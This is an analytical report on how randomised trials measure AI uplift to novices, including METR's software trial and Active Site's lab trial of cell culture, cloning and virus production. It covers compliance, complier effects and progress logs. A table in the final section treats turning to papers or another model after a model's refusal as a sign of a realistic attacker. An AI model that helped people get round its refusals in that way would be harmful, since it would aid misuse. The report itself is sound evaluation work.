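Developers rarely used AI in the recordings of tasks where METR had forbidden it. They did so in 3 of the 54 labelled recordings (5.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 15%), at least once apparently by accident. If that interval holds for all 110 completed tasks in that condition, developers used AI in between 2 and 17 of them. The true rate may be higher, because developers recorded themselves and anyone who meant to break the rule could leave the recorder off.

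METR also stopped collecting work from one developer because of widespread cheating in the first set of tasks, and excluded that developer's tasks from all results. Removing people after random assignment can make the arms less comparable. That risk is smaller here because every developer worked under both conditions, so the exclusion removed tasks from both arms.

Unfinished work is a more serious complication. Developers completed the 246 tasks in METR's estimate, but they failed to finish another 13 and deliberately dropped 24, most often because the task was too hard. If they gave up on hard tasks more readily when they couldn't use AI, the remaining no-AI tasks would be easier, and the estimate would overstate how much AI slowed developers down. Becker and colleagues reviewed the dropped tasks and found no sign of this. Among developers who left no assigned task unfinished, the slowdown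 was still 21%.

In Scale AI and SecureBio's trial, the platform recorded the AI arm's queries, but Zhang and colleagues could not rule out AI use elsewhere. AI use by control participants usually shrinks the gap between the arms, so it is less of a concern here, where accuracy still rose by about 12 percentage points, than in a trial that found no effect. If everyone in the AI arm used AI and one control participant in ten secretly did so with the same benefit, the gap without that secret use would have been 12 ÷ 0.9, or about 13 points.

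### What researchers should track

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, recommends that researchers track actual AI use by objective means, such as activity logs, browser extensions, screen recordings and restrictions on access to the models. It advises them to define compliance in terms they can check, such as using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. It also advises them to record the degree of partial compliance and compare non-compliance between the arms.

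None of the three trials published a measure quite like this. Active Site's minimum of one interaction is far looser than the 80% example. Hong and colleagues don't report how many participants used AI in most of their sessions, although this should be easy to calculate from the logs. METR's recordings come closer because they show the share of tasks in which developers prompted a model, but only for the tasks METR labelled.

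The 80% threshold is arbitrary. A participant who asks the AI for a complete plan on the first day may not need it for most of the later work, while another may open it for every task and ignore the answers. Publishing the whole distribution, such as the number of participants who used AI in none, a quarter, half or nearly all of their sessions, would be more informative. Readers could then apply whatever threshold suited their question.

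The guidelines also recommend monitoring use during the trial, with thresholds set in advance that trigger a review or a pause. This could prevent an expensive trial from running to completion with participants barely using the AI. But if staff respond to low use with reminders, like METR's emailed tips, they give participants help that an attacker wouldn't get. Reminders might also encourage the overuse that some of METR's developers reported, although Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who reported overuse and those who didn't.

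The best time to deal with non-use is before the trial starts. Researchers can run a pilot to see whether people ignore the AI, and decide whether to study people who are allowed to use AI or people whom staff push to use it. They should also choose the main estimate in advance. Otherwise they could calculate several after seeing the data and report the one they liked best. The guidelines recommend the intention-to-treat estimate as the main result and the complier average causal effect as a check on it.

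### Three ways to estimate the effect

The intention-to-treat estimate is the difference between the arms as assigned, so it keeps the benefit of randomisation. It also estimates how much people like the participants would gain from being given access to the AI, even though some wouldn't use it. A reader worried about misuse may instead want to know how much a person gains by actually using the AI.

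A per-protocol estimate drops everyone who broke the rules and compares the rest. People who follow the rules may differ from people who don't, and the two arms have different rules, so the people left in each arm may no longer be similar.

The complier average causal effect avoids dropping anyone. It takes the difference in outcomes between the arms and divides it by the difference in AI use:

effect among compliers = (success in AI arm − success in control arm) ÷ (AI use in AI arm − AI use in control arm)

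Compliers here are people who would use AI if assigned to the AI arm and would not use it if assigned to the control arm. Suppose that 30% of the AI arm and 20% of the control arm succeed at a task, and that 80% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm use AI. The intention-to-treat estimate is 10 percentage points. The effect among compliers is

(30% − 20%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 10 ÷ 0.75 = 13.3 percentage points

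To see why the division works, imagine 100 people in each arm. Five would use AI whatever the researchers told them, which explains the 5% in the control arm. Twenty would never use it, which explains the 20% of the AI arm who didn't. The other 75 are compliers. Assignment doesn't change whether the first two groups use AI, so it shouldn't change how many of them succeed. All ten extra successes in the AI arm must then come from the 75 compliers, and 10 ÷ 75 is 13.3%.

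The table shows one possible set of successes for the example, in which the people who never use AI are unusually able and don't need it.

| Group | People in each arm | Successes in control arm | Successes in AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use AI | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Never use AI | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Compliers | 75 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 30 |

A per-protocol analysis would keep the 80 people in the AI arm who used AI, of whom 20 succeeded (25%), and the 95 people in the control arm who didn't, of whom 18 succeeded (18.9%). The estimated effect would be 6.1 points, less than half the true effect among compliers, because the analysis drops the able people who never use AI from the AI arm but leaves them in the control arm.

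The error can go the other way. Suppose instead that the people who never use AI are the least motivated, and only 2 of the 20 succeed in each arm. To keep the totals the same, 16 compliers must succeed in the control arm and 26 in the AI arm. The per-protocol estimate then compares 28 out of 80 with 18 out of 95, a difference of 16.1 points. The overall results, the rates of use and the effect among compliers are unchanged, but the per-protocol estimate rises from 6.1 to 16.1 points because different people chose not to use the AI.

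### What the complier estimate assumes

The calculation is easy, but it depends on several assumptions beyond random assignment. The most demanding is that assignment affects the outcome only by changing whether people use AI. If people in the control arm are discouraged because they didn't get the AI, or the AI arm also gets better software, the estimated effect of AI use will include differences in outcomes that AI use didn't cause.

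In METR's trial, for example, dividing the slowdown by the difference in how often developers prompted a model would treat the recordings without prompts as unaffected by AI, although autocomplete may have helped or hindered the developer in many of them. Some developers also used a different code editor when they couldn't use AI, and working in a less familiar editor might have slowed them down in the AI condition for reasons unrelated to AI. Becker and colleagues looked only at developers who used comparable editors in both conditions and found a slowdown of 24%. This makes the editor an unlikely explanation but doesn't address the effect of autocomplete.

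The estimate also assumes that nobody would use AI only if the researchers forbade it. This is usually plausible, though a large group may include a few such people. Another assumption is that one person's assignment does not affect another's outcome. If members of the AI arm share what they learned from the chatbot, the control arm benefits without using AI, and records of AI use will not show it. Active Site guarded against this by putting the arms in separate rooms and blocking email and messaging on the study's devices, though it could not stop people from talking after a session.

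Assignment must also change AI use by a reasonable amount for the formula to give a useful estimate. In the hypothetical trial at the start of this report, 40% of the AI arm and 35% of the control arm used AI, and the average scores were 41 and 40. Dividing the one-point difference in scores by the difference in AI use (0.05) gives 20 points, the benefit the example assumed. But a real trial's estimate would have a margin of error. If the difference in scores were 1 point plus or minus 6, the estimated effect among compliers would be 20 points plus or minus at least 120, which is too imprecise to be useful.

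Even in a better trial, the division does not make the evidence stronger. With 100 people in each arm, the 10-point difference in the earlier example has a 95% interval of about −2 to 22 points. Dividing by 0.75 gives roughly −3 to 29. The estimate is larger, but the interval is wider and still includes zero. A difference of exactly zero stays at zero however few people used the AI.

The estimate applies only to compliers, the 75 people who do as the researchers ask, and an attacker may not resemble them. The five people who would use AI even when forbidden are arguably closer to a determined attacker. Because those five use AI in both arms, the trial can't measure how much AI helps them.

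### When the records of use are wrong

The intention-to-treat estimate doesn't depend on knowing who used AI, but the complier estimate does, so errors in the measured rates of use carry over into it. The table below shows the effect of those errors alone. Throughout, the arms differ by 10 points and the true rates of use are 80% and 5%, so the correct complier estimate is 13.3 points.

| Error in the records | Recorded use, AI arm | Recorded use, control arm | Estimated effect |
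|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% | 13.3 points |
| Logs miss a quarter of the AI arm's users | 60% | 5% | 18.2 points |
| Control users all deny it | 80% | 0% | 12.5 points |
| Logs count everyone who logged in as a user | 100% | 5% | 10.5 points |

The estimate comes out too high if the records understate the difference in AI use between the arms, and too low if they overstate it. Errors that are equally common in both arms don't cancel out. Suppose the records correctly identify 90% of users and wrongly label 10% of non-users as users, in both arms. Recorded use would then be 74% in the AI arm and 14% in the control arm. The recorded difference is 60 points when the true one is 75, and the estimated effect rises to 16.7. The recorded difference equals the true difference multiplied by (detection rate − false alarm rate), which here is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

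Mislabelling is at least as bad for a per-protocol analysis, because it puts AI users into the group that supposedly worked without AI. It can also defeat the purpose of the exclusions, because the analysis removes a control participant who admits to using AI once but keeps one who used it every night and lied about it.

Errors are likely to differ between the arms because researchers measure AI use differently in each. Active Site has detailed logs for the AI arm but only a single survey question for the control arm. The logs will catch nearly all use of the study's own tools, while the survey will miss anyone who didn't want to admit using AI. This probably exaggerates the difference in AI use between the arms and makes the complier estimate a little too low.

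About 97% of Active Site's AI arm (75 of 77) used AI at least once, as did 5.3% of the control arm by their own account. The AI arm's success rate in cell culture was 13.6 points higher. Dividing that by the difference in AI use between the arms (0.92) gives an effect among compliers of about 14.7 points. The effect would be about 16.4 points if the seven control participants without survey data had all used AI, and about 21 points if a third of the control arm had secretly used it.

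For the main outcome, completing the whole core workflow, the AI arm did 1.4 points worse (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9). Dividing by 0.92 makes this 1.5 points worse (about −10.7 to 7.5). So neither a failure to open the AI nor contamination on the scale that participants admitted to explains the null result. The interval is wide mainly because only nine people succeeded in total.

These calculations treat someone who asked the AI one question as fully assisted. A researcher could instead count only serious use. If only half of the AI arm and still 5% of the control arm met that definition, the estimated cell-culture effect would be 13.6 ÷ 0.45, or about 30 points. This estimate is correct only if lighter use had no effect. If a single good answer saved some participants from a basic mistake, their success would be wrongly counted as an effect of serious use. The stricter the definition of use,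 the less plausible it is that lighter use had no effect, so a large estimate based on "serious users" deserves suspicion.

### Why Active Site's regular attenders are not its AI users

Hong and colleagues report one comparison that reached statistical significance only after exclusions. Among everyone assigned to each arm, 53 of 77 people with AI (68.8%) and 42 of 76 without it (55.3%) succeeded at cell culture. After those exclusions, in the per-protocol set, the figures were 51 of 64 (79.7%) and 40 of 64 (62.5%). The gap grew from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points, and the one-sided p-value fell from 0.059 to 0.025.

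The per-protocol analysis does not show that AI worked better for people who used it properly, because it selects participants mainly on attendance. To be included, participants had to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions, or succeed at all five tasks, and meet the minimal engagement criterion. An independent committee that did not know who was in which arm decided whom to include, using attendance logs and the times at which people completed tasks. Someone in the AI arm who came every day but hardly used the AI would qualify, as would a regular attender in the control arm who admitted to using AI at home.

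The gap grew because the exclusions removed people who mostly failed whether or not they had AI, as one would expect of people who left early or missed many sessions. Two of the 13 people removed from the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture, as had two of the 12 removed from the control arm. Removing them raises the success rate in both arms and widens the gap between them, even without any difference in how much people used AI.

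The comparison may still be useful. If assignment did not affect who kept attending, the regular attenders in the two arms are comparable, and 17.2 points is a fair estimate of the benefit for persistent novices. That estimate could be more relevant to misuse than the figure for all participants, since a person trying to build a weapon would presumably persist. Each arm had 64 regular attenders, and their average scores for prior biology experience were similar (4.6 out of 30 in the AI arm and 4.3 in the control arm), which mildly supports the assumption that assignment did not affect attendance.

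Even if the arms lost equal numbers of people, they could have lost different types of people. AI might have kept some struggling participants going by giving them something to try next, while causing others to quit in frustration at its mistakes. The inclusion rule also selects partly on the outcome, because it admits people for succeeding at all five tasks. This would normally bias the comparison, but Hong and colleagues report that all 128 people in the set attended at least 35 sessions, so it seems to have made no difference here.

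Hong and colleagues rightly made the comparison of everyone assigned their primary analysis and used the per-protocol set to support it. The cell-culture result for regular attenders suggests that AI may have helped with this task, but it was one of several secondary comparisons, and they did not adjust for the number of tests.

### Does heavier use lead to better results?

In Active Site's trial, neither tokens per session nor the number of images uploaded significantly predicted success at cell culture, and Hong and colleagues wrote that participants who used the models more "did not perform better". If AI helps, one might expect people who use it more to do better, which medical researchers call a dose-response relationship.

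Participants who used more tokens did somewhat better in this sample, but the data are compatible with heavier use going along with a clearly lower success rate, no difference, or a much higher one. The odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation in tokens was 1.39 (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). The AI arm's success rate of 68.8% corresponds to odds of 2.2. Multiplying by 1.39 gives odds of about 3.1, or a success rate of 75%. At the ends of the interval, the rate would be 61% or 86%. For images, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

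A more precise estimate would still not show whether heavier use causes success. The trial randomly assigned access to AI, but participants chose how much to use it. Diligent participants may ask more questions and also take more care at the bench, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. Struggling participants may ask more questions because their cells keep dying, which would make it look less helpful.

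The second pattern could hide a real benefit. Suppose, for example, that capable novices use AI lightly and 80% of them succeed. Weaker novices would succeed 55% of the time with light use, but they run into trouble, ask the AI far more questions, and succeed 80% of the time. Heavier use has raised their chances by 25 percentage points, but because light and heavy users succeed equally often, an analysis of tokens and success would show no association.

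Ability seems to matter in Active Site's data. Across both arms, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (interval 1.24 to 2.94). If ability is also related to how much people use AI, it could distort the result for tokens in either direction. Adjusting for the test score would help, but nobody measured how badly each person's cells were doing when they asked for help, which may influence AI use the most.

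The measure also averages tokens over all sessions, so it doesn't separate questions about cell culture from questions about the other tasks participants were working on at the same time. Someone who succeeded at cell culture in the third week and then spent a month asking about DNA assembly would look like a heavy user, even though most of those tokens came after the cell culture had succeeded. Researchers could improve the measure by counting only questions about the task that were sent before the first success or a fixed date. They would still have to account for people who asked more because they were failing.

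Even a truly flat relationship between the amount of AI use and performance would not mean that AI access was useless. The first few answers might provide most of the benefit, such as a usable procedure and a list of materials, with later questions adding little. Access would then help a great deal, but using 500,000 tokens rather than 100,000 would make no difference. Comparing the randomised arms measures the benefit of access, whereas comparing heavier and lighter users shows only how performance varies with the amount of use, which was not randomised.

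Such comparisons can change easily, as METR's data show. Developers with up to 50 hours of experience with the code editor Cursor showed no clear improvement as experience grew. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which raised the possibility that AI helps only after long practice. After METR published the study online, a second developer reported having made a mistake in the survey and having had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. That developer was slower with AI, and according to Becker and colleagues, moving this person into the experienced group would reduce its estimated speedup from 25% to roughly zero.

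To learn whether heavier use helps, researchers could randomise how much people can use the AI. For example, they could split the AI arm into groups allowed 10 messages a day, 50 a day or as many as they liked. Comparing the groups as assigned would show the effect of a larger allowance, even if some people didn't use all of theirs. Strict limits would probably lead people to pack several questions into each message, so researchers would need to look at the content of the messages as well as their number.

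Researchers could also randomise training. Active Site gave all participants a four-hour introduction to using AI before assigning them to arms, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials could offer stronger and more frequent training. If a random half of the AI arm received it, researchers could measure how much better that half did. They could not use the complier formula to convert that difference into an effect per extra prompt, though, because good training would change the quality of people's prompts as well as the number.

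## Where did participants' time go, and at which step did they stop?

Counts of prompts and tokens measure how much participants used the AI, but not what it replaced or where it stopped being useful. Labelled screen recordings show how participants divided their time, and dated task logs show how far each one got. METR's software trial has the most detailed recordings, and Active Site's biology trial has the most detailed task logs.

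### How METR's developers spent their time

Becker and colleagues kept 74 of the 128 recordings that METR labelled for analysis, 44 from tasks where developers could use AI and 30 from tasks where they could not. The labels fall under eight headings, including writing code, reading or searching for information, prompting an AI, waiting for its output, reviewing that output, and being idle.

Developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it prompting, waiting (about 4%) and reviewing or cleaning up the AI's output (about 9%). The average task took two hours, so that is roughly five minutes of waiting and eleven of reviewing or cleanup. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. One developer said they used Twitter while waiting, and another never waited more than about 20 seconds.

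Because labellers started with the shorter recordings, the 4% may understate waiting across the trial. One developer said the AI took a couple of minutes on larger restructuring jobs, which are more likely to appear in long recordings. Many developers also did not record the changes they made after another programmer's review. These changes took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but if it is real, the recordings omit more of the work in the AI condition, and some of that work was probably correcting the AI's code.

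The total times seem more reliable, because the developers' reports and the recordings gave almost the same slowdown (24% and 25%). But Becker and colleagues don't say whether that comparison included the recordings that differed from the reported time by more than 20%, which they removed from the analysis of activities. If it excluded them, some of the agreement came from that exclusion. The comparison also doesn't test whether the labellers divided the time correctly.

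### Why time shares do not explain a slowdown

The activities that AI added don't necessarily explain the slowdown. In the invented example below, a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 120 minutes with it. The shares of time spent waiting and reviewing match METR's.

| Activity | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 min | 30 min | −10 |
| Reading and searching | 25 min | 20 min | −5 |
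| Testing and other work | 30 min | 36 min | +6 |
| Idle | 5 min | 9 min | +4 |
| Prompting | 0 min | 9 min | +9 |
| Waiting | 0 min | 5 min | +5 |
| Reviewing AI output | 0 min | 11 min | +11 |
| Total | 100 min | 120 min | +20 |

Percentages of the slowdown don't mean much here, because the developer also saved 15 minutes of coding and reading. Waiting and reviewing take 16 minutes, or 80% of the slowdown, but adding the time for prompting brings the total to 25 minutes, or 125%. Shares of total time can also hide changes. Testing and other work takes 30% of the time in both columns, although it grew by six minutes. Becker and colleagues avoid this problem by charting average minutes as well as shares.

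Even an accurate record of the minutes spent on each activity doesn't show how much time removing one would save. If the AI had answered instantly, this developer might have saved five minutes, or none if she was using the wait to plan her next change. If she had skipped the review, she might have saved eleven minutes and then lost thirty to a bug. The cause of a delay may also be something the activity labels don't cover. A developer who is too optimistic about AI may use it for a job she could do faster by hand, which adds to her time prompting, waiting, reviewing and testing.

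Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, with the other ten unclear, and they warn against relying heavily on any single piece of evidence. They list slow AI responses as unclear and unreliable AI output as a likely contributor, partly because of the 9% of time spent on review. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because eleven minutes of review still saves time if it replaces thirty minutes of writing. The developers' low acceptance rate for AI suggestions (under 44%) is more persuasive, as is the account of a developer who spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the changes and solved it without AI.

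An experiment could test one explanation at a time. For example, METR could delay the AI's replies on a random half of the tasks and measure how much longer those tasks took. Becker and colleagues instead compared types of task, and found a larger slowdown on the kinds of work developers had more experience with. This suggests that AI helps experts less, but familiar tasks may also differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways.

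### When one person runs several agents

Dividing up a developer's time makes sense only if the developer does one thing at a time. By the time of METR's second experiment, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, though it regards this as a smaller problem than some developers refusing to work without AI.

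Suppose a developer starts three agents on three tasks at nine o'clock, divides her attention equally among them, and has all three finished by ten. Each task would have taken her 45 minutes by hand.

| Way of counting | Time per task with AI | Compared with 45 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| From start to finish | 60 minutes | 33% longer |
| Her own attention | 20 minutes | 56% shorter |

Both counts are accurate. She has done two and a quarter hours' worth of work in an hour, but a trial that recorded start and finish times would find that AI slowed her down. The problem is worse if the trial assigns AI task by task, because she could let an agent work on a task where AI is allowed while she writes the code for a no-AI task by hand. The same minutes would then count towards both conditions.

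METR analyzed Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members, counting each person's active time only once, however many agents were running. It then had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output without AI. Dividing the estimate by the active time gave ratios from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, and the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

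METR treats these ratios as soft upper limits on how much more productive the staff became. The language model's estimates were usually longer than people's when METR compared the two. Staff also gave agents work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of one person's work, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. METR studied only seven people, so it can't tell whether running more agents caused the larger savings.

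METR's analysis suggests that trials in which people do one task at a time may understate uplift, and that future trials should allow parallel work or set larger tasks. A misuse trial could instead measure how much of a fixed task list each person completes by a deadline, which avoids dividing an hour between agents. The list would have to be fixed because some developers in METR's second experiment attempted different types of task when they had agents, and some produced work of different quality with AI.

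Asking people how much AI helped is not a good substitute for process data. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group of how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR suspects that its staff had its earlier findings in mind, so their answers may have depended partly on what they had read.

### How far Active Site's participants got

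Participants in Active Site's trial also worked on several tasks in parallel, though without agents. To measure their progress, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the pipetting exercise into 22 ordered steps. Molecular cloning (assembling the two DNA molecules) had seven steps, and cell culture, virus production and measuring RNA had five each. In cell culture, for example, participants reported starting, thawed the cells, and had to keep them healthy through three transfers to fresh containers.

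On 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached the step. The exception was completing the cloning task. This is weaker evidence than the same result across 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches the last step of a task also counts at every step before it, so an early lead can carry through the whole task.

A lead in one task can also carry over to the next. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, which 53 people in the AI arm and 42 in the control arm did. The published rates imply that 14 of the 53 and 9 of the 42 went on to produce enough virus. At the control arm's rate, about 11 of the AI arm's 53 would have done so. Nearly half of the AI arm's lead in virus production may therefore come from having more people eligible to try.

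Seven of the 22 steps measure activity, not whether the work was correct. Four are participants' reports that they had started a task, and three are requests for materials, whether or not the materials were right. An AI that only made people more willing to try things would raise completion rates on all seven.

Each task had one preregistered milestone, which is a stricter measure of partial progress. The table compares these milestones with final success, using success rates derived from the published differences and ratios.

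| Task | Milestone, AI arm | Milestone, control arm | Success, AI arm | Success, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 75.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 28.6% | 23.7% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 13.0% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| RNA measurement | 18.2% | 9.2% | 10.4% | 6.6% |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The results also depend on how a step is defined. In the virus task, the milestone required more than 25% of the cells to take up the DNA, and ten people in each arm reached it. The step analysis lowered the threshold to 5%, which put the AI arm ahead at that step and raised the number of steps at which it led from 20 to 21. The lower threshold may still be the better choice, because 14 people in the AI arm produced enough virus but only 10 reached the milestone, so people could produce enough virus without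 reaching it.

In the cloning task, 12 of the 77 people in the AI arm finished, close to the 14 of 76 in the control arm. Among those who reached the milestone, ten of 22 in the AI arm didn't finish, compared with four of 18 in the control arm. This difference doesn't show that AI became a handicap, because random assignment made the whole arms comparable but doesn't ensure that the people who reached the milestone were. If AI brought some weaker participants that far, more of the AI arm would be expected to fail afterwards.

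### What the ordinal regression adds

Hong and colleagues used ordinal regression to analyse the furthest step each participant reached in a task. The method uses the order of the steps without assuming that they are equally far apart. This suits a trial in which reporting a start takes a moment and assembling a correct DNA molecule can take weeks.

The regression estimates one odds ratio for each task and applies it at every step. With an odds ratio of 1.5, for example, if 50% of the control arm reached a step, 60% of the AI arm would reach it. If only 10% of the control arm reached a step, about 14% of the AI arm would.

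The Bayesian analysis combines the data with mild starting assumptions to estimate how probable each possible odds ratio is. The probability that the ratio was above 1, meaning that the AI arm tended to get further, ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. These percentages measure confidence in the direction of the effect, not its size. At 81%, there is almost a one-in-five chance that AI made no difference or hindered participants.

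A single odds ratio also fits the cloning task poorly. The AI arm's odds of reaching the milestone were about 1.29 times the control arm's, but its odds of completing the task were 0.82 times the control arm's. The regression averages over such differences, so its estimate can favour the AI arm even on a task that arm completed slightly less often. That is reasonable for a measure of progress, but a reader worried about misuse may care mostly about completion.

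### Finishing cell culture sooner

On average, the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier than the control arm (33.3 versus 39.3 days; 95% interval for the difference, 1 to 11 days). Hong and colleagues used restricted mean survival time, which in effect counts anyone who hadn't succeeded by the end of the study as having taken the full 53 days. The averages therefore include the 31% of the AI arm and 45% of the control arm who never succeeded.

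The six-day gap therefore arose because more people in the AI arm succeeded and because those who did tended to succeed sooner. The control arm's average was about 14 days short of the maximum, or 25 days for each person who succeeded. If the AI arm's successes had come no earlier than the control arm's, its higher success rate alone would have produced a gap of about 3.4 days. By this rough calculation, which ignores complications from people who left early, the higher success rate accounts for more than half of the gap.

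Half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31 and half of the control arm by day 45. The AI arm needed a median of three attempts, compared with four in the control arm. The median participant passed the pipetting exercise about a day sooner with AI. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in timing for the other tasks or for the core workflow as a whole.

Because participants chose what to work on, an early finish in one task might only mean that they prioritized it. Hong and colleagues therefore treat time to completion as a sign of overall efficiency rather than a direct measure of speed at each task. A log of the hours each person spent on each task would help separate speed from priority.

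### Faster requests, but not faster correct requests

For the cloning task, participants had to choose from 17 ready-made DNA fragments and request suitable reagents. The AI arm submitted its first requests sooner than the control arm, but the two arms reached correct requests at similar rates. The AI seems to have sped up planning without making the plans more likely to be right.

A researcher would have found clear uplift at this stage by logging only the first request, but almost none by logging only the first correct request. Researchers need the chat transcripts to tell whether the models or the participants' questions caused the errors. Wrong answers from the models were common in those transcripts.

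A future trial could also use the two measures to test whether manual skill explains the failures. SecureBio and RAND's later analysis found that a 2026 model recommends the right fragments. If that is correct, an AI arm with current models should reach correct requests sooner than a control arm. If it did but still rarely completed the task, manual skill would become a more likely explanation.

### Which analyses were planned

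Researchers who choose steps, thresholds and models after seeing the results have many opportunities to find a favourable pattern, even if they don't mean to. Readers therefore need to know which analyses the researchers planned before seeing the results.

| Analysis | Result | When the researchers planned it |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the core workflow | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Preregistered as the main outcome |
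| Milestones | AI arm ahead in three of four tasks | Preregistered |
| Time to success | Cell culture about six days earlier | Planned before unblinding, as exploratory |
| Model pooling all tasks | Success about 1.4 times as likely | Post hoc |
| Step-by-step progress | AI arm ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Exploratory, with no statement of whether it was planned |

The results in the last two rows favour AI most consistently. They may well be right, since low completion rates left the main outcome with little power to detect an effect, and partial progress is a sensible place to look for one. But they are better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial, which could fix its steps and thresholds in advance, than as evidence that outweighs the preregistered result.

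### Best guesses every half hour

The tasks in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial had no physical steps to log, so Zhang and colleagues used the best guesses and confidence ratings that participants gave every half hour. They used these to learn when the AI helps most, when it stops helping, and whether it ever makes answers worse.

In most of the task sets, the AI arm's scores rose over time while the control arm's scores hardly changed. Extra time therefore mainly helped participants who had AI, and a trial that stopped after the first half hour would probably have found less uplift. For questions with several correct options, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many options a participant would have to add or remove to match the right answer. The AI arm was closer to the right answer at every checkpoint, so its advantage did not depend on all-or-nothing marking.

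The exception was the long virology problem, where the AI arm's scores fell slightly over time. Only about 15 people attempted it, and they worked through its parts in a fixed order, so chance or harder later parts could explain the decline as easily as bad advice from the AI.

Such curves can mislead when people finish at different times. Suppose six of ten participants solve a problem within an hour and leave, and one of the remaining four has the right answer at the next checkpoint. The success rate among those still working is 25%, but seven of the original ten have solved the problem. Carrying each person's last answer forward avoids this false decline, but it assumes that people who left would not have changed their minds.

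Participants in the AI arm were more confident than those in the control arm at every checkpoint, and better calibrated. But confidence was a poor guide to progress in both arms. When participants were 100% confident, their average accuracy was about 45% with AI and 35% without. Using rising confidence as a sign of progress would badly overestimate how far participants had got.

### Where people stopped in the Los Alamos pilot

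*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* includes day-by-day results from ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had laboratory experience. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. Over three days, they had to get bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA, grow the bacteria and make them produce a harmless protein, and prepare a sample for testing.

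| First attempt | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Completed day two | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Completed day three | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

Most failures came on day two, when participants had to pick a colony of bacteria, grow it to the right density and start protein production. Overall, three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

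One more person in each arm succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four with AI and two without, although Romero-Severson and colleagues give the control total as three. Experts helped participants who got stuck, for instance with writing a better prompt, and gave brief guidance before second attempts. The results therefore understate how often participants would have stopped without help. A dated record of every request for help would have shown the obstacles better than the pass rates did.

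According to the observers' notes, participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down because they had to sift through the text for what they needed. While preparing the study, the researchers had tried a version of ChatGPT that could also use audio and video, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should aim for this kind of description rather than statistical significance. Ten people can reveal unexpected problems, but deciding whether a model is dangerous also requires some idea of how common those problems are.

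Their most useful proposal is to split the procedure into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Because everyone attempts every segment, researchers can compare whole trial arms on each one, instead of only the participants who got that far. Active Site partly did this by supplying the DNA for virus production, so participants who failed at cloning could still try to make virus unless they had also failed at cell culture.

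Splitting a procedure into segments makes it harder to estimate how many people could complete all of it, because multiplying the segments' success rates can give the wrong answer. In Active Site's trial, everyone who produced virus had already succeeded at cell culture, so completing the core workflow meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about 2.8% of the AI arm and 2.2% of the control arm would have done both. In fact 5.2% and 6.6% did, because the same people tended to succeed at both.

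## Did participants work the way a real attacker would?

Active Site's step logs show how far participants got, but a participant can get far by working in a way no attacker would. Suppose two novices each spend two days writing a plan, and each scores 40 out of 100. The first asks the AI for a complete plan in the first hour, pastes it into her document and spends the rest of the time formatting it, since she earns the same whatever she hands in. The second chooses an approach, checks the AI's main claims against published papers, finds that the approach needs equipment he couldn't obtain, and starts again with another. Researchers can learn more from the second novice's score about what AI would do for a determined person.

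A participant's logged strategy is plausible if the sequence of goals, information sources, checks and abandoned routes resembles what a motivated attacker with a given set of resources would do. A student alone with a laptop would work differently from a group with money and a trained biologist. Researchers therefore need to describe the attacker's skills, budget, helpers and time before they read any logs, because almost any sequence will resemble what some attacker would do.

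| Part of the path | Fits a motivated attacker | Suggests an effect of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Lowers the aim when it proves too hard | Disputes the assigned aim |
| Information sources | Tries papers or another model after a refusal | Gives up at the first refusal |
| Checks | Compares the AI's claims with an independent source | Checks only that the plan covers the marking scheme |
| Abandoned routes | Drops a route because of cost, risk or new evidence | Drops a route because the session is ending |

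### Three ways to judge a path

One method is to have experts rate the steps a participant took without knowing the participant's arm or score. The score should be hidden because raters who know that a plan did well tend to judge its steps more favorably. The arm is harder to hide, since only one arm's logs contain conversations with an AI. Researchers could rewrite every log as a neutral timeline, with entries such as "asked a question", "checked the answer elsewhere" and "changed approach". But this would remove the wording, which raters often need to judge whether a question was good. A bigger weakness is that few biosecurity experts have observed someone planning a biological attack. Their ratings may agree closely just because they have read the same reports.

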